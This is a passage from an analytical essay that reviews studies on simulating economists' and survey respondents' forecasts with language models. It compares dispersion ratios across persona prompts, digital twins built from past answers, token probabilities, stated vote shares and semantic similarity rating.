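But these standard deviations almost certainly pool forecasts from many quarters. The same table compares kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values, and the simulated kurtosis for housing starts exceeds the human one by 769. The kurtosis of *n* numbers can't be much more than *n*, and the human panel has had only about 40 members, so a single survey couldn't have produced a gap that large.

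Pooled standard deviations mostly reflect how the economy changed over 25 years, so they would hardly change if all disagreement disappeared from the simulated panel. Unemployment had a standard deviation of 2.04 points over the period. If a panel's average forecast varied that much and its members' forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.2 points within each survey, the pooled standard deviation would be √(2.04² + 0.2²), or 2.05. If the members agreed completely, it would be 2.04.

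Errors in the model's replies can also look like disagreement in these figures. For housing starts, which usually run at about 1.3 million a year, the pooled standard deviation was 57.6 million higher in the simulated panel and the mean was 2.43 million higher. Roughly one reply in 560 near 1,400 instead of 1.4 would produce both gaps, so the model probably answered in thousands instead of millions occasionally.

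The better evidence is a set of graphs that compare the two panels' forecasts in four individual surveys, from 1999, 2008, 2020 and 2023. Some distributions match almost perfectly, including those for unemployment and real GDP one quarter ahead in the survey from the third quarter of 2008. Others differ noticeably, including those for inflation in the same survey and unemployment early in the pandemic. Forecasts of real GDP were unusually spread out in both panels during the pandemic, so the simulated panel's disagreement did respond to events at least once. Hansen and colleagues found no general pattern and concluded that the match depends heavily on the variable, the horizon and the quarter.

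These graphs cover four of the 100 surveys and don't give figures for the spread in each, so they show neither that the simulation generally matches human disagreement nor that its spread was always too narrow. Settling the question would take a dispersion ratio for each survey.

### 2,368 personas for the European survey

*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) measured the spread within each survey. It simulated 50 quarterly rounds of the ECB's SPF, from the start of 2013 to the second quarter of 2025, using GPT-4o at a temperature of 1. The 2,368 personas came from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million synthetic descriptions of people. Each persona answered every round, which gave 118,400 sets of forecasts for euro area inflation, core inflation (which excludes food and energy), GDP growth and unemployment.

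The table shows the standard deviation of the forecasts in the median round, in percentage points. The last column gives the dispersion ratio.

| Forecast | Simulated panel | Human panel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 | 0.18 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 | 0.04 |
| GDP growth, current year | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.22 |
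| GDP growth, long term | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.06 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.24 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 | 0.04 |

Most of the simulated interquartile ranges were zero, which means that at least the middle half of the personas gave the same number. If forecasts were given in tenths of a percentage point, a standard deviation of 0.030 would mean that about 210 of the 2,368 personas were a tenth of a point above or below the others, who all agreed. The human panel, which averaged about 56 forecasters per round, had more than five times that spread.

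Human forecasters disagree three times as much about unemployment in the long term as in the current year, presumably because recent data are little help in predicting the distant future and they have to rely on their own view of how the economy works. In the simulated panel, disagreement instead fell by half over the same horizons.

None of this harmed the simulation's accuracy. In seven of the 16 comparisons for 2013–2023, the simulated and human medians had the same average error. The simulation was clearly better on GDP growth two years ahead (an error of 0.60 points against 0.90 for the human median) and worse on current-year unemployment (0.20 against 0.10).

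### How much of this was the design?

Iadisernia and Camassa may have removed some of the variety when they chose their personas. They searched PersonaHub for descriptions that mentioned monetary policy or the ECB, then deleted any that named real people and dropped near-duplicates, which left about 43,000. GPT-4o mini then kept only those that were connected with Europe, dealt seriously with monetary policy and were neutral in tone. A description counted as neutral only if it expressed no opinion, and the instructions gave "skeptical of" and "optimistic about" as examples of phrases to look for.

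One rejected persona was a bank economist who was optimistic about American growth and worried about deflation in Europe. She might well forecast lower inflation in the euro area than her colleagues would. (She also failed the test for a European focus.) One persona that passed was a financial economist who studies how closely the euro area's economic cycle follows that of the US. Nobody could guess from that research interest whether this economist expects inflation of 1.7 or 2.3 percent.

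The screening made sense for Iadisernia and Camassa's main question, whether expert personas improve accuracy, but it means their result applies to neutral specialists in monetary policy. More opinionated personas might have disagreed more.

The rest of the prompt also gave the personas little reason to differ. They all saw the same recent data, the full text of the ECB's latest press statement and the median forecasts from the previous round of the survey. The sample prompt for early 2013 listed median inflation forecasts of 1.8 percent for 2013 and 2014, 1.9 percent for 2015 and 2.0 percent for 2017. With no other forecast to start from, any persona could sensibly repeat those numbers. Real forecasters can look up the same medians, but they also have their own forecast from the previous quarter and usually a reason for it.

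There are signs that the model copied from the past medians it was given. The simulated and human forecasts had exactly the same error in 84 percent of the comparisons for long-term inflation in 2013–2023, and in 94 percent for long-term core inflation. Equal errors nearly always mean equal forecasts. But the personas could also have reached these forecasts without copying, since long-term inflation forecasts tend to stay close to the ECB's target of about 2 percent. Iadisernia and Camassa suggest that future work run the simulation without the past medians, which would help separate the two explanations.

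Iadisernia and Camassa also ran the same prompt 100 times per round without the biographies and compared the median forecast's errors with those from the runs that included them. The average difference was 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.31) and is too small to matter to anyone using the forecasts. They say this partly contradicts Hansen and colleagues, who concluded that personal characteristics meaningfully improve the forecasts. The conflict is slight, since most of the improvements that Hansen and colleagues found in their American study were not significant either.

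This test compared accuracy, not spread, and Iadisernia and Camassa don't report how much the 100 runs without a persona varied within a round. The small spread in the simulated panel could therefore have come from the biographies, from randomness in the model's replies, or from both. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up:

σ²(panel) = σ²(biographies) + σ²(randomness)

If the runs without a persona had a standard deviation of 0.025 points for current-year inflation, for instance, the biographies would account for √(0.030² − 0.025²), or about 0.017 points. Even if randomness contributed nothing, the biographies would account for only 0.030 points, less than a fifth of the human spread. The missing comparison would show where the simulated panel's disagreement came from, but that disagreement would still be small.

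Both studies gave the model past medians and used closely related models, so the narrow European results make the near-perfect matches in some of the American graphs harder to explain. One possible reason is that the surveys ask for answers in different forms. The US survey asks for some variables as levels, so a forecast of real GDP might be 19,254 billion dollars, and small random differences in the later digits will spread the answers out. The European survey asks for growth in percent, so personas' answers differ only if they are at least a tenth of a point apart. GPT-4o mini is also smaller than GPT-4o and may be less consistent. Neither study tested these explanations.

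### Experts with expectations of their own

Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, gave their simulated experts more than a biography. Each expert was an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools and sources of data that it can consult before answering. The agents had three modules:

| Module | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Professional background | The expert's profile, from official websites or LinkedIn |
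| Knowledge acquisition | Professional knowledge, from search engines |
| Prior expectations and perceptions | What the person already expected or believed about variables such as inflation and unemployment |

Lin and colleagues used these agents to repeat an experiment in which households and experts had predicted how four standard economic shocks would affect inflation and unemployment. (The simulated households had different modules, including one that supplied posts from the social media platform X.) The distributions of the agents' answers were similar in shape to the human ones, and closer to them than the distributions from a model with only a written prompt. But Lin and colleagues still describe the agents' answers as more homogeneous than humans'. The agents' written explanations, like people's, traced chains of cause and effect from a shock to its consequences, but they used fewer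 different chains.

Lin and colleagues then removed the modules one at a time. Across the household and expert agents, the module that gave them prior expectations did the most to reproduce the distribution of answers. The other modules, including professional background, mainly made the agents' reasoning more like human reasoning.

This is an improvement on biographies alone, but it works partly because the researcher has put some human disagreement into the prompt. Suppose each agent's answer is a weighted average of its own prior expectation and a view that all the agents share, with a weight of λ on the prior:

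answer = λ × prior + (1 − λ) × shared view

The standard deviation of the answers is then λ times that of the priors. If the priors have a standard deviation of 0.24 points and λ is 0.7, the answers will have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. All of the disagreement in the answers comes from the priors. That may be good enough when the new question is close to the old ones, but it doesn't show that the model could predict how far experts would disagree about an unfamiliar one.

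When a survey lacks the necessary details about individuals, Lin and colleagues' framework lets researchers assign prior expectations to agents at random or have a language model invent them. Random matching can produce a realistic spread of inflation forecasts, but it can also attach one person's expectations to another person's career, so the panel may be wrong about which economists expect high inflation.

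### Why a biography adds so little

The framework that Hansen and colleagues set out for their own study helps to explain the problem. They write a human forecaster's prediction as

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*x*, *z*) + γ(*w*ᵢ) + *e*ᵢ

Here *x* is the public data and *z* is everything useful that the data leave out, such as private insight and intuition. The function *f* turns both into the best possible forecast, which is the same for everyone. Each forecaster's prediction differs from it partly because of their personal characteristics *w*ᵢ, whose effect is γ(*w*ᵢ), and partly because of individual factors *e*ᵢ that those characteristics don't capture.

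A simulated forecaster receives *w*ᵢ but not *e*ᵢ. If the two effects are independent, and the model predicts the effect of the characteristics perfectly but adds no randomness, the dispersion ratio will be the square root of the share of human variance that the characteristics explain. The ratio would be 0.32 if they explained 10 percent of the variance, and 0.5 if they explained 25 percent. The ratio of 0.18 for current-year inflation in the European study is consistent with characteristics that explain about 3 percent.

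Career details probably don't explain much of the disagreement among real economists. Gordon and Dahl found that sharing an employer or a doctoral university made no detectable difference to how often Clark Center panelists agreed. Patton and Timmermann (2010) studied how forecasters' disagreement about growth and inflation changes with the forecast horizon. They found that differences in forecasters' prior beliefs or models of the economy matter more than differences in the information they receive, which are not a major source of the disagreement. The usual biography doesn't describe a forecaster's prior beliefs or model, and two forecasters with doctorates from the same university and jobs at similar banks can use quite different models. Most SPF members also adjust their model's results by judgment, according to a Philadelphia Fed survey that Hansen and colleagues cite.

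So making the personas more vivid may not help. It could widen the spread by exaggerating the differences between employers or universities, but the simulated panel lacks disagreement among people with similar biographies.

Random draws from the model could reproduce that disagreement only if its probabilities for a given persona matched the spread of forecasts among real people who fit that description. GPT-4o's probabilities were evidently far more concentrated, even at a temperature of 1. Preference training and the past medians in the prompt may each be partly responsible.

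A persona changes the description of the speaker, but the same model still interprets the same data using the same training. An economist who moves from a university to a bank may get new colleagues, new data and a different forecasting model. Changing "professor" to "chief economist" in a prompt provides none of these. The language model can rely only on what it learned in training about how chief economists differ from professors, which probably includes very little about how their forecasts of next year's inflation differ.

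Biographies work better when the training text connects a trait with an answer. Iadisernia and Camassa point to Zarifhonarvar's simulations of inflation surveys, in which personas with different political leanings showed a partisan bias like the one in human surveys. Political commentary is full of claims about which party causes inflation, so a model has many examples to learn from. The risk is that personas become caricatures, especially of experts, whose answers can differ from what their reputations suggest, as Acemoglu's did in the poll on institutions.

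A researcher could go further and write an opinion into the biography, for instance by describing an economist who believes that rapid money growth will soon push inflation up. This would probably change the forecast, since ordinary biographies leave out this kind of economic reasoning. But if 12 of 40 personas hold that belief because the researcher gave it to them, their number is not evidence of how many real economists hold it, and the researcher would need to learn that from another source.

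Even accurate information about economists' opinions would leave much of their disagreement unexplained. In the survey by Fuchs and colleagues, respondents' values and their estimates of economic quantities together explained less than 40 percent of the variation on the average policy question. Even if the personas included all of this information and the model used it perfectly, the panel's dispersion ratio would be at most about 0.63, by the same square-root rule.

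## Giving the model each respondent's past answers

A forecaster who has expected higher inflation than her colleagues for three years will probably do so again, whatever her degree or employer. Her past answers therefore give the model some information that a biography leaves out, such as how readily she uses the ends of a scale. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, usually built from that person's own data. Researchers can build one from survey answers only if they can link each person's answers over time, as the CFO Survey allows.

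### 6,075 answers from finance chiefs

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manish Jha matched simulated answers to 6,075 real ones from CFOs at 1,218 public companies between 2002 and 2025. The main question asked CFOs to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. For each real answer, GPT-5.4 played that company's CFO on that date. It could search the web but was told to ignore anything dated after the survey. The survey never publishes individual answers, so the model can't have memorized them.

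Every prompt contained a profile of up to 12 items, such as the executive's name and the company's industry, sales and headquarters. If the executive had answered before, the prompt also included up to 12 of their scores from the previous three years, the average of those scores, and the model's earlier forecasts for them. A sample prompt lists past scores of 55, 58 and 60, an average of 57.7, and earlier forecasts of 54.3, 56.7 and 59.0. The prompt instructed the model to treat the past scores as a "strong prior" and depart from the pattern only if new information clearly contradicted it.

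Graham and colleagues ran each prompt three times and averaged the replies. Replies to the same prompt varied little, since about 96 percent of the variance came from differences between prompts.

Within an average quarter, the twins' scores had a standard deviation of 12.3 points, compared with 16.5 for the real CFOs. The dispersion ratio averaged 0.75, but it was 0.90 for people whose earlier answers were in the prompt and 0.26 for people answering for the first time. The variance among the twins of first-time respondents was about 7 percent of the human variance. The model had these respondents' names and companies and could look them up, but their ratio was not much higher than the 0.18 that biographies produced for current-year inflation in the European survey.

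Pooling all the quarters makes the twins' spread of opinion look closer to the CFOs' than it is. The pooled standard deviations are 16.2 for the twins and 17.6 for the CFOs, a ratio of 0.92. The twins' average optimism moved more from quarter to quarter than the CFOs' did (9.5 points against 6.7), which offset the twins' lower disagreement within each quarter.

### Predicting individual answers

Because each twin has a human counterpart, Graham and colleagues could also test whether optimistic CFOs had optimistic twins. When one twin's score was 10 points higher than another's, its CFO's score was 5.7 points higher on average. The twins' scores explained 27 percent of the variation in the real answers overall, but 10 percent when the prompt contained no earlier answers, 33 percent when it contained one to three, and 49 percent when it contained more.

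Those three groups consist of different people, so Graham and colleagues also took 3,594 responses and generated each forecast again with parts of the prompt removed:

| Information in the prompt | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile | 9.5% |
| Web search | 9.5% |
| Profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Past answers | 30.8% |
| Past answers and profile | 35.7% |
| All three | 37.5% |

Even the first three figures may overstate how well the model captured differences between individual CFOs. About a seventh of the variation in the CFOs' answers comes from changes in their average between quarters (6.7²/17.6² = 0.14). A model could explain that much by using economic news to predict each quarter's average, even if it gave the same prediction for every CFO.

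Past answers were clearly the most valuable input. But Graham and colleagues don't report the spread of the forecasts from these shorter prompts, so the ratios of 0.26 and 0.90 still come from different people. Most of the gap would probably remain if the people were the same.

### How much could copying achieve?

A program that just repeated each person's past average would also produce a wide spread. Take five invented CFOs:

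| CFO | Last three scores | Past average | Score this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 45, 45 | 40 | 45 |
| B | 50, 60, 40 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 65, 55, 60 | 60 | 75 |
| D | 70, 60, 80 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 85, 75, 80 | 80 | 80 |

The respondents' average past scores have a standard deviation of 14.1, and this quarter's scores have one of 17.5, so copying the averages gives a dispersion ratio of 0.81. The averages also explain 47 percent of the variation in this quarter's scores. Copying only each respondent's most recent past score gives a ratio of 0.96. Neither method uses any information about the economy or the companies.

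A simple model shows what copying might achieve in the real survey. Suppose a share *s* of the variance in CFOs' answers reflects steady differences between people, and the rest is passing mood that changes independently each time. Averaging *n* past answers keeps the steady part and shrinks the rest, so

dispersion ratio = √(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

variation explained = *s*²/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

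If *s* is one-half, copying the average of two past answers gives a ratio of 0.87 and explains 33 percent of the variation. With six past answers, the ratio is 0.76 and the share explained is 43 percent. The real twins had a ratio of 0.90 and explained 33 percent with one to three past answers and 49 percent with more. Copying could therefore produce results of about this size, but the value of one-half is a guess, so the comparison doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 was copying.

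The twins also differed from each other more than their accuracy justified. A 10-point gap between two twins corresponded to a gap of only 6.0 points between the two CFOs when the prompt included one to three past answers, and 7.4 points when it included more. Copying past answers would produce a similar pattern, because it treats passing moods as lasting opinions, and averaging more answers reduces that error.

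Graham and colleagues tested the simplest version of this objection, that the model repeats the person's last answer. They took 1,980 responses from people who had also answered the previous survey and put the twin's score and the last answer into the same regression. The twin's score had a coefficient of 0.52 and the last answer 0.22. In a larger sample, which used the latest answer from any earlier quarter, the coefficients were 0.58 and 0.09. The twins were therefore doing more than repeating the last answer, but they didn't use all the information in it, since it remained significant at the 5 percent level in two of the four versions of the first test.

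This control doesn't rule out the possibility that the twin copied the average of the respondent's last four answers, which was in the prompt. In the simple model above, the last answer adds no predictive power to a regression that already includes that average. A twin that just printed the average would therefore account for all the predictive power in the regression.

Firm fixed effects provide a stronger test of whether the twins only repeat each CFO's usual level of optimism. They subtract each company's average from the twin's scores and the CFO's, so steady differences between people can't contribute to the result. Graham and colleagues combined them with quarter fixed effects, which remove changes that all CFOs share. The coefficient on the twin's score fell from 0.57 to 0.28 but remained clearly above zero. The twins' scores therefore tracked some of the changes in individual CFOs'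 optimism.

However, a person's optimism can drift over several years, and an average of recent answers will drift with it. Graham and colleagues neither included that average in the regression nor compared the twins with a forecast calculated from the past scores alone, so they did not measure what the model adds. Their regressions also concern accuracy, so even a better control would not show how much of the spread came from the model.

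Gemma 4, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), produced almost the same results without web search. It explained 26.3 percent of the variation, compared with 26.9 percent for GPT-5.4. Graham and colleagues conclude that the predictive power comes from the design of the prompt rather than from one company's model. That seems right, and it also fits the view that the past answers account for most of the predictive power, since both models received the same ones. They don't report the spread of Gemma's answers.

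The twins explained 24 percent of the variation in CFOs' optimism about their own companies, but only 7 percent of the variation in expected revenue growth, which is less stable.

### What past answers add to demographics

Research on the general public compares digital twins given a person's past answers with twins given only demographics, such as age and education, and the results vary widely. Much of this work uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that basic twins built from it are 71.7 percent accurate, which is 87.7 percent of the benchmark set by people answering the same questions twice.

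Digital twins are about as accurate without the past answers as with them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins on 164 outcomes from 19 studies. According to the summary in Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), accuracy was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' for 154 of the outcomes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, in a similar comparison on the same dataset, providing 500 past answers slightly reduced accuracy, from 0.765 to 0.757.

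Kinzinger and Hartmann found much larger gains in a German household survey. They built twins of 500 people with three open-weight models and tested them on 183 questions. Adding up to 728 past answers to the demographics had these average effects:

| Measure | Demographics only | All past answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with credit for near misses | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with the real people | 0.29 | 0.51 |
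| Dispersion ratio | 0.98 | 1.09 |

With demographics alone, the twins disagreed almost as much as the real people, but the correlation of 0.29 means the unusual answers often went to the wrong twins. Adding past answers made the spread slightly too wide but matched answers to the right people much better. In one set-up, past answers raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the questions that were hardest to guess without personal information, and by 2.2 points on the easiest. This is encouraging for anyone trying to simulate dissenters, whose answers are by definition not the obvious ones.

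The German questions may be unusually easy to predict from past answers, though. Many concern work, housing or family, where one fact about a person often implies another. Only about seven of the 183 test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Economists' votes on new policy questions are probably harder to predict.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch panel to test twins on answers that the same people later gave to different questionnaires. GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer 47.8 percent of the time with no personal information, 50.7 percent with background facts, and 53.1 percent with a summary of past answers plus the most relevant ones in full. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real distributions fell from 0.530 to 0.375 and then to 0.306. Past answers noticeably improved the predicted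 answer distributions but improved individual predictions only slightly.

Jia and colleagues also grouped the real people by how similarly they answered, then did the same separately for their twins. For GPT-5.4, the two sets of groups had almost nothing in common, even when the model was given past answers. Such twins can match the vote shares without reproducing how each person's answers are related, and so can repeated replies from one model.

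### A test with named economists

The Clark Center's named votes would be well suited to building digital twins of its economists, but nobody appears to have published a test of this. Gürdal and Torul gave their models no past votes, and their imitations of Acemoglu, Cochrane and Saez relied on what Claude had learned in training. The blog pstblog (2016) combined 8,402 panel votes with each economist's training, field and career length and found no clear differences between groups, but it didn't try to predict anyone's votes.

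A researcher could give the model each panelist's votes, confidence ratings and comments up to, say, the end of 2023, and have it predict that panelist's later votes. The Kent Clark Center's *Chad Syverson* page lists 29 votes by Syverson, a Chicago Booth economist, alongside the panel's median vote on each statement. He matched the median 18 times. Six of his other votes were on the same side as the median but stronger, one was weaker, and in the remaining four either he or the median was "uncertain". From these votes, the model could learn that Syverson is fairly willing to choose the strong options, but very little about when he would dissent, because he never took the side opposite the median.

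The researcher should hold out whole polls, because statements in the same poll are closely related. In a poll on rent caps, Syverson strongly disagreed that a 5 percent cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off and strongly agreed that it would substantially reduce the supply of apartments. A model given either vote could probably guess the other.

If the full record is too long for the prompt, researchers should use a fixed rule to choose which votes to include. *Necessary for What?* (2026) selects eight past answers by a rule that doesn't depend on what the respondent said, so a researcher cannot pick the most helpful ones. The votes should also be included in their original form, not summarized. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that summaries turned an answer at the end of a six-point scale into a plain negative, and a similar summary would lose the difference between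 Syverson's "disagree" and "strongly disagree". *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes the wider evidence on summaries as mixed.

The twins would then have to beat three simpler methods.

The CFO Survey repeats its question every quarter, so a simple baseline can copy each respondent's previous answer. Most Clark Center statements are new, so there the baseline would have to copy the panelist's vote on the most similar earlier statement. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) used this kind of baseline in two surveys about vehicles. The language models usually beat it, but in one survey their advantage disappeared when they had few past answers to work from. For economists, the baseline would also have to recognize when similar statements are worded in opposite directions, as the two on rent caps are.

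Giving every panelist the panel's most common answer would match 52.4 percent of individual votes, by Gürdal and Torul's count. Beating this would be impressive, because the most common answer is unknown until the panel has voted. A fairer baseline would use the model's own guess at the most common answer, made without seeing any panelist's past answers.

**A statistical model.** The researcher could give panelist *i* a score on statement *j*:

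score = *m*ⱼ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here *m*ⱼ is how strongly a typical panelist would agree with the statement, and *a*ᵢ is this panelist's general readiness to agree. The term *x*ⱼ measures how far the statement favors government intervention, and *b*ᵢ is how much that affects this panelist's answer. Random error and four cut-off points turn the score into probabilities for the five answers. Letting the cut-offs differ between panelists would capture habits like Syverson's. The earlier votes provide estimates of *a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and the cut-offs. For a new statement, *m*ⱼ and *x*ⱼ have to come from its wording, perhaps through a language model's rating. Methods that learn only from a table of past votes, like those that recommend films, can't estimate these two values for a statement nobody has voted on. *Aplaud* (2026) also criticizes such methods for ignoring a question's content.

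Even twins that beat all three at predicting individual votes could produce a panel with too little dissent if each gives only its most likely vote. The researcher should therefore ask each twin for probabilities and draw its vote from them.

Researchers could also test the twins by swapping their records, so that each gets another panelist's. The panel's spread should hardly change, because the same records are still in use. If individual predictions don't get worse, the records aren't helping the model predict how a particular economist will answer.

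Even a successful test would cover only economists with a voting record. For new panelists and nearly everyone else in the profession, the model would have to rely on a biography, as it did with the first-time CFOs.

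## Getting a whole distribution from one answer

A digital twin needs a voting record, which most economists don't have. A researcher who only wants a panel's vote shares can skip simulating individual panelists and estimate the share for each answer from a single reply. The estimates can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, from figures it states, or from the wording of its explanation. A researcher can also train the model on past vote shares so that its probabilities resemble them.

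### Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens

If the prompt labels the five Clark Center options A to E, a researcher can read the model's probabilities for those five tokens and rescale them to add up to 100 percent. These are the vote shares that repeated replies at a temperature of 1 would eventually produce. They show whether the model gives "agree" a probability of 55 percent or is certain of it, which Gürdal and Torul's votes at temperature 0 could not show.

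In chat models, these probabilities are usually far too concentrated. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats or the people of a given country. The questions covered American opinion, global attitudes and interest in recent books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers for three ways of getting a distribution from a model. An even split among the options scored 0.363.

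| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers written in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

All three sets of token probabilities did worse than the even split. Ignorance of public opinion can't be the only reason. When Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin came up heads and asked it to simulate a flip, its token probabilities were still badly off. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar failure with repeated replies. On real opinion questions, 57 of 100 persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls.

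Models without chat training give less extreme probabilities. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on American opinion questions. The chat version often put most of its probability on one label, such as A. Its token probabilities had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.308 from the real answers, compared with 0.173 for the base version. The base version was barely closer than an even split across the answers, which scored 0.178.

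The order of the options also affects token probabilities, which is why Grief-Albert and colleagues preferred written replies. Averaging over shuffled orders helps with most multiple-choice questions, but an agree–disagree scale has only two natural orders to average over, forwards and backwards.

In Meister and colleagues' tests, rescaling the probabilities with a temperature lowered GPT-4's distance to 0.273, but Llama 3's only to 0.469. The right temperature also depends on how divided the economists are, which is the same drawback as with raising the temperature in repeated sampling.

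### Asking for the vote shares

The last column of the table comes from a much simpler method. The researcher asks the model what percentage of the group would choose each answer, and the model replies with a list of figures. The model is then forecasting a poll rather than answering as an economist. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted this method because of Meister and colleagues' results.

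Claude Opus stated the most accurate percentages, but its error rose by 44 percent when it had to write out 30 individual answers instead. Part of any such increase is sampling error, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115. On the American opinion and book questions, GPT-4's stated percentages were also closer to the truth than people's guesses, with an error of 0.204 against 0.250. Meister and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because people are poor judges of what others think and nobody would base a social survey on their guesses.

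Newer models do better. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the answer shares on their 59 Pew questions about the economy, for Americans in general and for six groups. Its estimates had an average total variation distance of 0.142, compared with 0.271 for an even split. In a panel of 40, an error of 0.142 would put about six people in the wrong answer category.

In the same study, the preference training that turns a base model into a chat model raised the error of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's sampled answers from 0.274 to 0.427, but lowered the error of its stated shares from 0.223 to 0.185. Qwen3 14B followed the same pattern, while a smaller Olmo model's stated shares got slightly worse. The trained models had therefore mostly kept or improved their knowledge of how opinions are distributed, even though their own answers reflected it less accurately.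 To learn how divided a group is, it is better to ask the model what share of the group holds each view than to sample the model's own answers.

None of these studies asked about economists, but the method is easy to apply to Clark Center statements. Adding the results of similar past statements to the prompt may improve it. In Meister and colleagues' tests, four of the five models became more accurate when the prompt included the real answer shares for the five most similar questions, and the Clark Center has published hundreds of such shares. Because these results are public, a test would need statements whose results the model can't recall.

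The estimates would also have to beat a constant forecast. A model could score fairly well by giving the economists' average mix of answers for every statement, but its estimates would not distinguish settled statements from contested ones. It would be more revealing to check whether the model's estimated share of dissenters rises on statements where real dissent was higher.

Stated shares also don't include individual votes, but a researcher who needs them can draw them from the shares with a random number generator. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models to draw answers in stated proportions. On opinion questions, the trained model followed those proportions more closely than the best prompting method did. With either approach, as with repeated replies, votes on different statements aren't linked the way one panelist's votes would be.

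### Turning an explanation into shares

Semantic similarity rating (SSR) turns a model's written answer into a distribution over the points on a scale. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) developed it for market research in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. A model playing a consumer describes in a sentence or two how likely it is to buy a product. A second program converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The more similar the consumer's text is to a reference statement, the larger the share of the distribution that point gets.

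Maier and colleagues tested this on 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 respondents. They scored each simulated distribution as 1 minus the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative shares. When GPT-4o had to give a number from 1 to 5, it nearly always chose 3 and scored 0.26. With SSR it scored 0.88. When another call to the same model read the text and picked a number, with the help of some examples, the score was 0.72, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not require embeddings.

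The 0.88 probably overstates how well the method works, because Maier and colleagues tuned the reference statements by hand to these 57 surveys. The survey results were also very similar, with an average rating close to 4 for almost every product, so one fixed distribution would fit them all quite well. Without the consumers' ages, incomes and other details, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced distributions that fitted better (0.91, up from 0.82). But its average ratings matched people's product preferences much less well, with the correlation falling from 92 to 50 percent of the highest value that the noise in the human data allows.

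Gürdal and Torul applied SSR to the short explanations that their 15 models gave for their votes. If *s*ₖ is the similarity between an explanation and the reference statement for answer *k*, that answer's share is

πₖ = exp(*s*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is a scale that the researcher chooses when converting similarities into shares, and has nothing to do with the model's own temperature setting. Gürdal and Torul set it to 0.01. Maier and colleagues used a different rule, which subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from each one and divides the results by their total, so that one answer always gets nothing. The choice matters a great deal, as an invented explanation shows:

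| Answer | Similarity | Share, *T* = 0.01 | Share, *T* = 0.1 | Share, Maier's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.60 | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| Disagree | 0.61 | 3% | 18% | 10% |
| Uncertain | 0.62 | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Agree | 0.63 | 23% | 22% | 30% |
| Strongly agree | 0.64 | 64% | 24% | 40% |
| Standard deviation | | 0.87 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The same text can yield a firm opinion or almost none, depending on *T*. Gürdal and Torul report that moderate changes in *T* don't affect their main findings, but a tenfold change clearly alters the spread. Nothing in the text determines the right value, so the only way to choose it is to fit it to human votes.

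### Wider answers, but less accurate ones

SSR gave a very different picture of the 15 models from their votes:

| Answer | Economists' votes | Models' votes | Models' SSR shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% | 22.3% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% | 24.2% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% | 18.7% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% | 13.9% |

The SSR distribution looks closer to flat than to the polarized U shape Gürdal and Torul describe, and it peaks at "agree". The pooled dispersion ratio rises from 0.90 for the votes to 1.31 for SSR, close to the 1.36 that an even split would give. Measured by total variation distance, SSR brings the shares closer to the economists' (from 0.30 to 0.23, with an even split at 0.26), but the Wasserstein distance increases from 0.30 to 0.43 because SSR puts so much weight on "strongly disagree".

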